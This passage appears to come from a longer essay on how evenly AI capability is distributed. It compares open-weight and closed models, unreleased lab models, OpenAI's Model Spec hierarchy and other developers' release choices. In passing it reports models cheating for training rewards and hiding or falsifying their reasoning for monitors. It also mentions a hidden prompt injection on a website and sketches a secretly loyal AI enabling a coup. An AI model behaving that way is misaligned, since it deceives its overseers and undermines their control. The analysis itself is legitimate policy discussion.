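Others have measured the lag differently. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the company Artificial Analysis to find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as a given open one. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of the lag in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Epoch's own results for hacking and for a test of reasoning about photographs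 of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Date of result | Ability measured | How far open models were behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | General | 3.4 months, for one leading model | yaroslavvb |
| August 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
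| October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

Models have been improving so quickly that a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In June, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By June, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. Benchmarks may also overstate how good open models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are usually more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores, because they have qualities that are hard to measure. That would matter most to people who use a model for many different problems, such as office workers.

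Still, people who rely on open weights are not always worse off than people who use ChatGPT. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.4 mini scored 148.7, about 7 points below the full GPT-5.4 and slightly below the open-weight Kimi K2.6, though its difference from Kimi is within the margin of error. So in the spring of 2026, the gap between OpenAI's free and paying users was about as wide as the gap between open and closed models.

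Few people can run the largest open models themselves. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, the model would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, as much as nearly 90 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. People who want to run a model on an ordinary computer have to use a smaller one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year.

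OpenAI has done little to narrow the gap between its open-weight and closed models since it released gpt-oss. The larger gpt-oss model scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, 9 points below GPT-5. The gap had grown to 17 points by the time GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026.

### The gap between laboratories and their customers

All these figures compare models that the public can use in some way. They exclude the most capable models, which their developers haven't released. In November, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than the ones they sold. Nobody outside the companies can measure this gap. Epoch AI's table includes one unreleased Google DeepMind system, an "AI co-mathematician", but has no score for it.

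Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Employees who fear a technology or own shares in it may exaggerate its power, but the companies' published work supports these accounts. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which human mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described an internal model called Model 2. Its staff used the model heavily for programming, agentic tasks and generating data, and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it trains but does not intend to sell. Model 2 was noticeably better than the previous model, but the improvement was smaller than an earlier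 one that year, so unreleased models are not always large advances.

The two gaps add up. If a laboratory's staff use a model for three months (an invented figure) before customers get it, and open models are four months behind what customers get, someone who depends on open weights is seven months behind the staff.

The gap between the laboratories' released and unreleased models is the bigger problem for the balance argument, because if the strongest AI is unreleased, nobody outside the laboratories has anything to match it. Mills reports that unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

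But the companies can't simply close the gap by releasing everything. Mills's sources say many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Researchers have found that some models cheat to earn rewards in training, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Releasing such a model would spread AI more evenly, but it would also give people an AI that nobody could control, as Scott Alexander objected in 2015.

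OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If it keeps training at the same speed, slower releases will widen the gap between the models it has and the models the public can use. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models, which would give everyone else time to catch up. The founders never suggested a pause as a way to spread AI evenly, but a pause could help do that as well as improve safety if all the leading laboratories stopped.

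### Results without the model

Others want the companies to keep their strongest models to themselves and let outsiders benefit through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. OpenAI has already shared mathematical results from an unreleased model. According to Mills, the model helped solve hundreds of problems.

Anyone can now read these results, build on them and teach them, and OpenAI can't take them back. A student with an old laptop has access to the same theorems as a professor at a rich university, so in this respect sharing results spreads the benefits of AI more evenly than selling subscriptions does. A reader who checks a proof doesn't have to trust the model that helped write it.

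But OpenAI chose what to ask. A mathematician who has spent ten years on another problem can't put it to the model, and one who is stuck halfway through a published proof can't ask the model to explain it. The founding sentence requires that people be able to use AI to pursue their own aims, and these mathematicians have received only some of what the AI produced. OpenAI also decides which results to share. It made its model's work in mathematics public, but in December it withheld its findings on cryptography.

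### Whose instructions ChatGPT follows

The Model Spec sets how far OpenAI's models should carry out the will of the person using them. OpenAI calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", but it also ranks instructions by who gives them. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

| Level | Who writes the instructions | Example |
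|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec | Don't help anyone make a bomb |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in messages added to the conversation | Take extra care with a user aged 15 |
| Developer | The business that builds a product on the model | Discuss only our own bank's loans |
| User | The person using the product | Compare these two banks' loans |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as defaults that context can override | Don't swear |

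This is the order in the October 2025 version. OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently on 18 August 2026, but its release notes list no change to the order.

In the table's example, a customer who asked the bank's chatbot to compare two banks' loans would not get the comparison, because the bank is the developer and its instruction ranks above the customer's. OpenAI argues that businesses with overly restrictive chatbots will lose customers to their competitors. That is reasonable if customers can tell what the chatbot is leaving out, but they may not know that the instruction exists, in which case they have little reason to leave over it.

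Users can easily override the lowest level. Someone who asks ChatGPT to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the model should generally make fun of a user who asks for it, despite a default rule against being abusive. Text on a website has no authority unless someone with authority grants it some. If a travel site contains a hidden command to book its most expensive room, the model should ignore it. These rules are meant to keep OpenAI's own taste and strangers' instructions from overriding the user's will.

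OpenAI can still overrule the user on more serious matters. The model should honour a user's request unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. If a farmer asks ChatGPT how to make an explosive to blow up a tree stump, the model should refuse, because a root rule forbids help with making bombs. It can still help him find a stump grinder or a licensed contractor. The farmer may explain that he lives alone, miles from anyone, but the explanation ranks no higher than the request. Even if he paid to build his own farming app on the model and wrote instructions that allowed explosives, those instructions would have only developer-level authority, which ranks below root.

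Even if the farmer is honest, the model can't distinguish him from a murderer who is lying about having a stump to remove. As OpenAI points out, the model rarely has information about a user's full situation or the safeguards outside the conversation. With more than a billion users, a rule that inconveniences many farmers may be worth it if it prevents one bombing.

If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, it would probably refuse at first, since developers usually train refusals into the weights. But he could train the refusal away, or download a copy that someone else had already altered. No company would see what he asked. He would then have an AI that followed his will without exception, but the murderer could have one too. The model would also be weaker, so it would be more likely to make dangerous mistakes in its instructions on explosives.

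The Model Spec also answers some of the questions that the founding sentence left open. If a man asks his AI to help him stop gambling, and later in the same conversation tells it to place a bet, the two instructions have the same rank. The later one normally replaces the earlier one, so the AI places the bet unless a higher rule forbids it or the instruction appears to be a mistake. An assistant should not recommend a hotel in return for payment from the hotel. OpenAI says it intends to optimise its models' answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or time spent on its site. It has also promised never to use system messages to make its own products, such as ChatGPT, deliberately less objective.

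OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide for themselves what is good for humanity. It calls benefiting humanity its own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI argues that if it trained models to judge which orders were good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This position is close to the individual standard in the founding sentence, with a short list of exceptions. It also shares that standard's drawback, because a hundred fishermen could each ask for help catching more fish without breaking any of the rules, even if together they overfished.

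But OpenAI writes the exceptions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted of an earlier version, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, that whoever holds the top level can change the rules below it. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change, and a broad group of its staff approves the final text. The public can read the document, criticise it and send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes. This process doesn't meet Altman's standard of democratic decisions, because users can't vote a rule in or out.

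OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can teach them the wrong lesson and can't cover every situation. A user may therefore get a refusal that OpenAI never intended, or help that it meant to forbid. OpenAI has published a set of tests of how well the models comply.

### Who can take access away

OpenAI regularly withdraws models from ChatGPT. On 13 February 2026 it retired GPT-4o and several others, and it later gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3, according to its release notes. When it retired the GPT-5.1 models in March, existing conversations with them continued automatically on newer models. Most people probably welcomed the upgrade, but a novelist who liked how GPT-5.1 edited dialogue could no longer choose it in ChatGPT. Businesses can sometimes keep using an older model through OpenAI's API.

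OpenAI can also change a model without removing it. On 10 January 2026 it reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on questions at the two lower settings, because it had observed that people preferred faster answers. By mistake, it also reduced the time at the "extended" setting, which people choose when they want the model to think longer. It restored the extended time on 4 February, so these users got less thinking than they had asked for over more than three weeks.

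Others besides OpenAI can limit access. An employer's administrator can decide which models staff may use. A business that builds on the API can close its product or rewrite its chatbot's instructions. The American government has also become involved. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported in June that investors and executives wanted fixed rules for access to frontier models rather than ad hoc decisions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was "hard to build when there's a moving target". OpenAI's founders, who were worried about Google, hardly discussed the possibility that a government could decide who gets a frontier model.

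OpenAI gives some people more access after checking who they are. Since August 2026 it has offered security specialists two levels of a service called Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Approved defenders can use it to find and fix flaws in systems they have explicit permission to test. This is a sensible way to give defenders a head start. But a small hospital's only technician, who may need the help most, has to ask OpenAI for approval, which it can refuse.

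### OpenAI's case for hosted access

OpenAI has a good case for running its models on its own computers, because hosted access reaches people who could never afford the hardware. Someone with a cheap phone can use a model that would not fit on 50 laptops, without installing or maintaining anything. In *Our principles*, Altman admitted that buying huge amounts of compute on a relatively small revenue looks "weird", and explained it by his belief in universal prosperity. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* summarises his view that powerful AI can't be offered widely without enormous data centres, even though they might seem to contradict decentralisation.

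This is a strong argument against expecting everyone to run AI at home, but people without hardware don't necessarily need the model's developer to host it. Other companies rent out computers that run open-weight models. In its own tests, Epoch AI used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks and GLM-4.7 through another, Together. If a host raises its prices or bans a customer, the customer can look for another company with the same model, whereas someone banned by OpenAI can't get GPT-6 from a rival. A poor user can therefore have the convenience of hosted access with some of the independence of open weights.

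OpenAI also argues that it can stop misuse. It monitors how people use its models, enforces its policies and can fix a fault for everyone at once. In June 2025 it released a new version of its o4-mini model, and its automated monitoring soon detected more content that needed checking. OpenAI went back to the old version within a week.

Keeping a model on a company's own servers prevents the most harm when nobody can download an equally dangerous one. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could build working attacks on Firefox by studying fixes that programmers had published but users had not yet received. It built attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed one click from the victim. If OpenAI refuses to help a criminal do this, the criminal can use GLM-5.3 instead, and no company can withdraw it. Epoch AI estimates that open models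 are six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. OpenAI can therefore expect to keep a new hacking ability from people it doesn't trust for roughly that long, and defenders have the same amount of time to use it first.

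## What OpenAI's retreat is evidence for, compared with other developers

OpenAI's founders wanted to spread AI broadly and evenly, but the company now keeps its strongest models on its own computers. This change has at least five possible explanations, which have different implications for whether the founders' plan could have worked.

The least flattering explanation for OpenAI's retreat is that openness was mainly a recruiting tool. In a January 2016 email, Sutskever gave recruitment as the reason for sharing everything at first. OpenAI says its aim is the same and only the means have changed. Murray and Andhov note that it still claims to honour its original deal, and Altman now presents hosted access as the way to reach everyone. Scott Alexander argued from the start that openness was unsafe, and Sutskever publicly took the same view in 2023.

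Karpathy's 2018 warning suggests a fourth explanation, that cost and rivalry would have made any leading laboratory less open. The fifth is that the plan failed because control over OpenAI itself remained concentrated, the danger Brockman and Sutskever raised in their "AGI dictatorship" email. After the board fired Altman in 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called it "undemocratic and unaccountable" and objected that it had relied on secret information, according to Fortune (2023). Murray and Andhov argue nearly the opposite, that the board was too weak to hold OpenAI to its charter. Both can be right, since a board can ignore the public and still be too weak to resist investors and staff.

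| Explanation | When openness should end | What the developer should withhold | What other developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | When pay or fame attracts researchers without it | Whatever no longer helps with hiring | Open up while they need staff |
| Same aim, new means | When another route reaches more people | Only what the public can do without | Use whichever route reaches the most people |
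| Safety | When a model becomes dangerous | Dangerous models and methods | Close at a similar level of danger, ahead or behind |
| Cost and rivalry | When there is a lead or a product to protect | Its best models, and methods rivals could use | Close when ahead, open up when behind |
| Control | Whenever it suits those in charge | Whatever they choose | Keep promises only if someone can enforce them |

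These explanations are hard to tell apart from OpenAI's history alone, because its models became more dangerous, more expensive and more profitable at the same time. Other developers had different combinations of danger, cost and profit.

| Developer | What it released | What it held back | Distance from the frontier | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama from 2023, two Muse models in 2026 | Its most capable Muse models | Close in 2024; its open models were behind in 2026 | Its advertising business |
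| xAI | Weights of older Grok models | Its newest Grok models | Close, but only with closed models | Musk and other investors |
| DeepSeek | Weights and detailed papers | Training data | Months behind | At first, its founder's hedge fund |
| Alibaba | Most of its Qwen models | Some of the largest | Months behind | Its shopping and cloud businesses |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo models with their data and code | Very little | Far behind | Paul Allen, later also public and company grants |

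### Meta's changes of direction

Meta launched its open-weight Llama models in February 2023 (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*), a few weeks before OpenAI published its secretive GPT-4 report. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025). That July Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it said matched the leading closed models.

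High costs alone therefore don't make a laboratory stop releasing its models openly. Llama was expensive to develop, but Meta earned its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving the model away. OpenAI had no other business to pay for its computers.

By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more guarded, writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes it as the first product of a multibillion-dollar overhaul and a team of expensive researchers. RTTNews reported that Meta was looking to sell access to the model to some outside developers, and that it planned $115 billion to $135 billion of AI-related capital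 spending that year. So Meta closed its best model just as it was preparing to charge for it. The timing also fits the recruiting explanation, because a company that can pay researchers enormous sums has less need to attract them with openness.

Four months later, on 10 August, Meta partly returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights and a licence that lets people alter and sell it. Nolan suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. On 12 October, Meta launched its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and offered access through its own API, according to its *Muse Wonder* (2026). Three days later it released the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open. OpenAI had done much the same with gpt-oss and GPT-5.

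Meta is still giving away a lot with Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion weights, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 816 gigabytes, so it just about fits. A small law firm could keep its clients' documents in the office and still use a strong AI that Meta could not switch off.

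The licence is less generous. Lambert (2026) explains in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta to build products on the model. That rule protects Meta's business but does nothing for safety, since criminals are unlikely to follow the licence. Lambert also notes that Meta gave the open version extra safety training, which he thinks lowered its score on a general index of ability by only about one point.

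Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance as reasons for keeping the most advanced models closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The security reason may well be sincere. But by the time Meta released Muse Spark Open, two Chinese models that Lambert ranks above it, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had been available for months. Releasing it therefore added little to the danger and gave up little competitive advantage, so we would expect Meta to do the same whether it was motivated by safety or by rivalry.

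### xAI, the Chinese developers and a non-profit

Musk founded xAI in 2023. He said he didn't want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI" (Hagy, 2023, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*). He had long feared this about Google, and by then he had OpenAI in mind too. But another large company adds only one more strong AI to the world, while the founding sentence promised one for each individual.

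xAI released the weights of its Grok-1 model in March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI. It released those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. At the trial in 2026, Musk conceded that xAI had not yet open-sourced its advanced models.

xAI's record is evidence against the idea that OpenAI closed because the wrong people ran it. At xAI, Musk had the control that his co-founders had refused him at OpenAI. He also had more money than almost anyone and an excellent reason to embarrass OpenAI by being more open, yet he still kept his newest models closed.

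The Chinese developers have stayed open while remaining fairly close to the frontier. Lambert writes that without two American releases in one week of October 2026, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that open-sourcing earned the company respect and made it more attractive to talented people. His account supports the recruiting explanation, although it concerns DeepSeek rather than OpenAI.

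But the Chinese developers are behind, and developers that are behind have good commercial reasons to be open. A German engineering firm might not want to send its designs to a server in China, but it could run a Chinese model on its own machines. Some of these developers also hold back their best work. In 2025 Alibaba released many Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest, on its own servers. Lambert reports that prominent open-model developers besides Meta now write revenue limits into their licences so they can claim a share of what hosting companies earn.

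No laboratory has yet taken a clear lead and released its best weights anyway. If a Chinese laboratory did so, cost and rivalry would no longer seem enough to explain OpenAI's secrecy.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, has kept the kind of promise that OpenAI gave up. It publishes the weights of its Olmo models, the text it trained them on, the code, and versions saved partway through training. Researchers can search the training data to check whether it contains a particular exam question, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for GPT-4.

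However, these models have never been near the frontier. In March 2025 the institute announced that an Olmo model had outperformed GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI had launched eight months earlier. That August, the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia gave the institute $152 million for five years of work, which is about half a day's worth of Meta's capital budget for 2026.

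So a laboratory can remain open and non-profit for years if, unlike OpenAI, it doesn't try to build the strongest AI. The institute's work is very useful to science, but the balance argument requires that a community be able to use its AI to resist someone with GPT-5, and a community that had only Olmo could not.

### Which explanation fits best

Cost and competition explain most of the pattern in what developers release. They tend to keep closed the models they hope to sell and the methods competitors could copy, and they give away models that are older, smaller or already behind their competitors' models. Meta could be an exception in 2024 because it made its money from other products.

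OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, although doing so would probably add little danger. The larger gpt-oss model, which OpenAI gave away in 2025, scores well above the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI has long sold better models. If OpenAI had changed only its means of spreading AI, or had withheld GPT-4 purely for safety, it could have released the weights by now, as xAI has done with some of its old models. GPT-4's weights would reveal the design that OpenAI left out of its 2023 report, which suggests that it is withholding them because of competition. OpenAI may also think that the release isn't worth the trouble, because it would have to test the model again for misuse.

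Safety explains some of OpenAI's decisions, such as delaying GPT-2 and keeping quiet about weaknesses in cryptography. In both cases, OpenAI withheld something specific that it thought people could misuse. Danger has not led every developer to keep its models closed, since the developer of GLM-5.3 released a model that can build working attacks on Firefox. But this may only mean that some developers are less cautious, not that OpenAI's caution was insincere.

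Recruiting better explains why OpenAI started open than why it stopped being open. It also does little to explain why Meta reopened some of its models in 2026, after it had already hired an expensive team.

OpenAI's claim that it has kept its original aim is hard to test, because it could describe almost any retreat as a new way of pursuing that aim. A company can make such a claim testable by saying in advance what would count as failure. For instance, it could promise to release the weights of every model within two years unless an independent panel found them too dangerous. Altman's principles of April 2026 contain no such promise. OpenAI does give a great many people free access, which is good evidence that it still wants AI to be widespread. But a company seeking future customers would do that too, and free access does not mean that AI is spread evenly.

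The lack of dispersed control better explains why nobody could stop the retreat than why it began. Even a board with sixteen independent members might have voted to take Microsoft's money. None of the five other developers gives its users a vote, so these comparisons can't show whether broader control would have kept a laboratory open.

Meta has taken a small step towards shared control. In August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the company's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check that each release met them. He said it was in nobody's interest for him to decide alone. But he acknowledged that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", and a founder who controls the votes can replace the directors. The new arrangement lets the board stop an unsafe release, but it doesn't let anyone require Meta to release a model it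 would rather keep.

### What one company's conduct can't show

OpenAI's retreat shows that a laboratory needing billions of dollars found it hard to keep publishing, but not that the world would be worse if it had continued.

Judging that would require comparing today's world with one in which OpenAI had published GPT-4's full technical details in 2023. More companies might have reached the frontier sooner, and one of them might have been careless. Universities might also have found faults that OpenAI missed, and customers might have had more developers to choose from. Nobody can observe that world, and reasonable people will disagree about which effects would have been larger.

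Developers react to one another, so looking at several of them provides much less evidence than it would if each had decided independently. Altman reconsidered open weights after DeepSeek released R1, and Nolan reports that Zuckerberg presents Meta's open models as a challenge to DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Comparing developers also raises a selection problem. Suppose ten laboratories begin equally capable and five of them stay open. If investors fund only closed models, the open five will fall behind within a few years, leaving only closed laboratories at the frontier. The open ones would have run out of money, but an observer might conclude that serious developers discover openness to be dangerous.

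How people use open-weight models is more relevant evidence on whether spreading AI is wise. Zuckerberg writes that when Hugging Face had a security incident in the summer of 2026, it relied on widely available open models to repair the flaws. If this was the attack that Mills reported, a laboratory's unreleased model did the damage and open models helped with the repair, which is how the founders hoped AIs would check one another. A single incident proves little, but researchers could count such cases over several years, along with the attacks that criminals carried out using open models.

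### The case for spreading AI, restated by Meta

Zuckerberg's essay is the closest modern equivalent of the founding sentence. He wants to distribute superintelligence widely and "give every person the ability to direct it". He also wants each agent to share its user's goals rather than the company's, within legal and safety limits. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety".

He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and can win in court even when in the wrong. If everybody had such a lawyer, trials would be fairer than they are now, because money would no longer buy a better argument. The example is persuasive for disputes settled in court, where a judge can make the loser pay. It is less persuasive for harms such as using AI to make a virus, because the person making it doesn't have to go before a judge.

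Zuckerberg seems to recognise this, because he doesn't rely on equal strength alone. He writes that the people who stop criminals "must always have a greater balance of power and resources". He proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that it can repair important systems before the public gets the final version. For biological weapons, he would rather control materials than knowledge, and he says he would change his strategy if harmful cases began to appear. This plan is more realistic than the one Altman gave Levy in 2015, but it would spread AI less evenly, since the state would have the strongest AI first.

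The hardest problem for his view is an AI that improves itself. He accepts that such an AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. He answers that companies should devote the "significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals.

A majority of the world's computing power would not be nearly enough to keep people's agents stronger than self-improving AIs. Suppose that self-improving AIs use 5% of that power and people's agents use the other 95%. If the self-improving AIs become 100 times as efficient and nobody else gets the improvement, their strength is 5 × 100 = 500, against 95 for everyone else. To remain weaker than everyone else's agents combined, they would have to use less than 1% of the computing power. Laboratories could restore the balance by passing each improvement on to everyone's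 agents, but they would have to do so quickly, and a company in a race would want to keep the improvement to itself. Zuckerberg also suggests that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time, but he admits that nobody should count on such AIs being benevolent if people aren't directing them.

He also argues that if billions of people come to trust personal agents, developers will have solved the problem of making AI serve its users. Mass use would reveal everyday faults, such as an agent that books the wrong flight, but people also trust products that work against them in ways they can't see. And an agent that behaves well while it is weak might not do so when it is strong.

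Fortune (2026) reports that critics called Zuckerberg's essay fantastical. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* shares the essay's aim but objects that "access is not power", because an agent from one of the world's largest platforms isn't under its user's personal control. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what people tell their agents. This would protect users' secrets, but Meta could still change how the agents behave. Open weights would answer the objection better, but Meta has not released them for its best models.

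### Defence, jobs and coups

Buterin wants to change which technologies people develop and share first. In January 2025, he restated his case for d/acc (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration). CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks* summarises it as favouring technologies that protect people without relying on a central authority. An indoor air filter that removes viruses is a good example. It protects everyone in the room and is almost useless as a weapon. Such technology addresses a weakness in the balance argument because it makes defence easier without helping attackers much.

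In a later essay Buterin proposed to "mandate more diffusion", according to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*. Companies would have to share technology, and outsiders could connect their own services to existing ones without permission. This would turn OpenAI's voluntary promise into an enforceable duty. But a law that forced companies to publish everything would also help careless developers, and published files can be copied much faster than defences such as air filters can be installed in every school. Besides defence, Buterin suggested in 2025 that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency.

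There is also an economic argument for giving people AI itself instead of a share of its benefits. Governments and companies invest in people partly because they need their work and taxes. A state funded by oil can neglect its citizens' education and still be rich, and a state funded by AI might do the same. It could also cancel its citizens' AI dividend once it no longer needed their work or taxes. People who owned useful AI and knew things that others needed would have more bargaining power. This is a serious objection to OpenAI's change in June 2016 from promising people AI to promising them its benefits.

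Having an AI may not keep someone in work. If a translator has one excellent AI and an agency has a million copies of it, the agency can do the job more cheaply. She might be safer with a share of the agency, or a legal right to part of its profits, than with an AI of her own.

A third argument is that AI could make coups easier. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to obey, and many coups have failed because those people refused. If AIs did those jobs and obeyed one person, nobody would be left to refuse. A chief executive could also have his company train a model to be secretly loyal to him, then sell it to the government. Whoever tried this would have to trust the AI with great power while removing the people who might notice it misbehaving, so the coup could end with the AI in charge.

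This is a strong argument against concentrating power. It supports having independent inspectors look for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest models, but it doesn't support giving everyone the weights. It also counts against the founding sentence's claim that AI should extend individual human wills. An AI that perfectly carries out its holder's wishes is what a coup leader needs, so the most powerful systems should refuse some orders, even from the people who run the company.

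### The case for a few guarded developers

The alternative is to leave the most dangerous models with a few developers and guard them well. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that governments should keep highly capable models and the chips that run them away from terrorists and hostile states, much as they control nuclear material. Wang now runs AI at Meta, where he releases strong models but keeps the strongest closed.

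Their argument is most convincing for a model that could help a few people make a pandemic virus, where one success is enough to cause a disaster. Inspectors can also watch three companies more easily than three hundred. Supporters of open models can reply that such a model doesn't exist yet and that, meanwhile, restrictions deprive people of privacy, choice and cheaper services. That is a fair point about today's models, but it gets weaker as models improve, because a released model can't be recalled.

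The weakness of the guarded approach is that it depends on the overseers. A government that supervises three companies might use their AI against its own citizens, and a company might ignore its supervisors. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not prevent his return, so a guarded laboratory would need overseers who could enforce their decisions against its investors, its staff and the ministers who buy its services.

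The writer Alex Chalmers takes a position between the two. According to Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Chalmers argues that decentralisation works only within a framework that can coordinate people, set limits and step in when something goes wrong. Such a framework might let anyone download a model that writes software, but keep a model that could design viruses in a few laboratories whose inspectors answer to a court. A model that is good at biology is a harder case, because it might help one user find a vaccine and another make the disease. The framework would have to specify who decides whether to release the model's weights.
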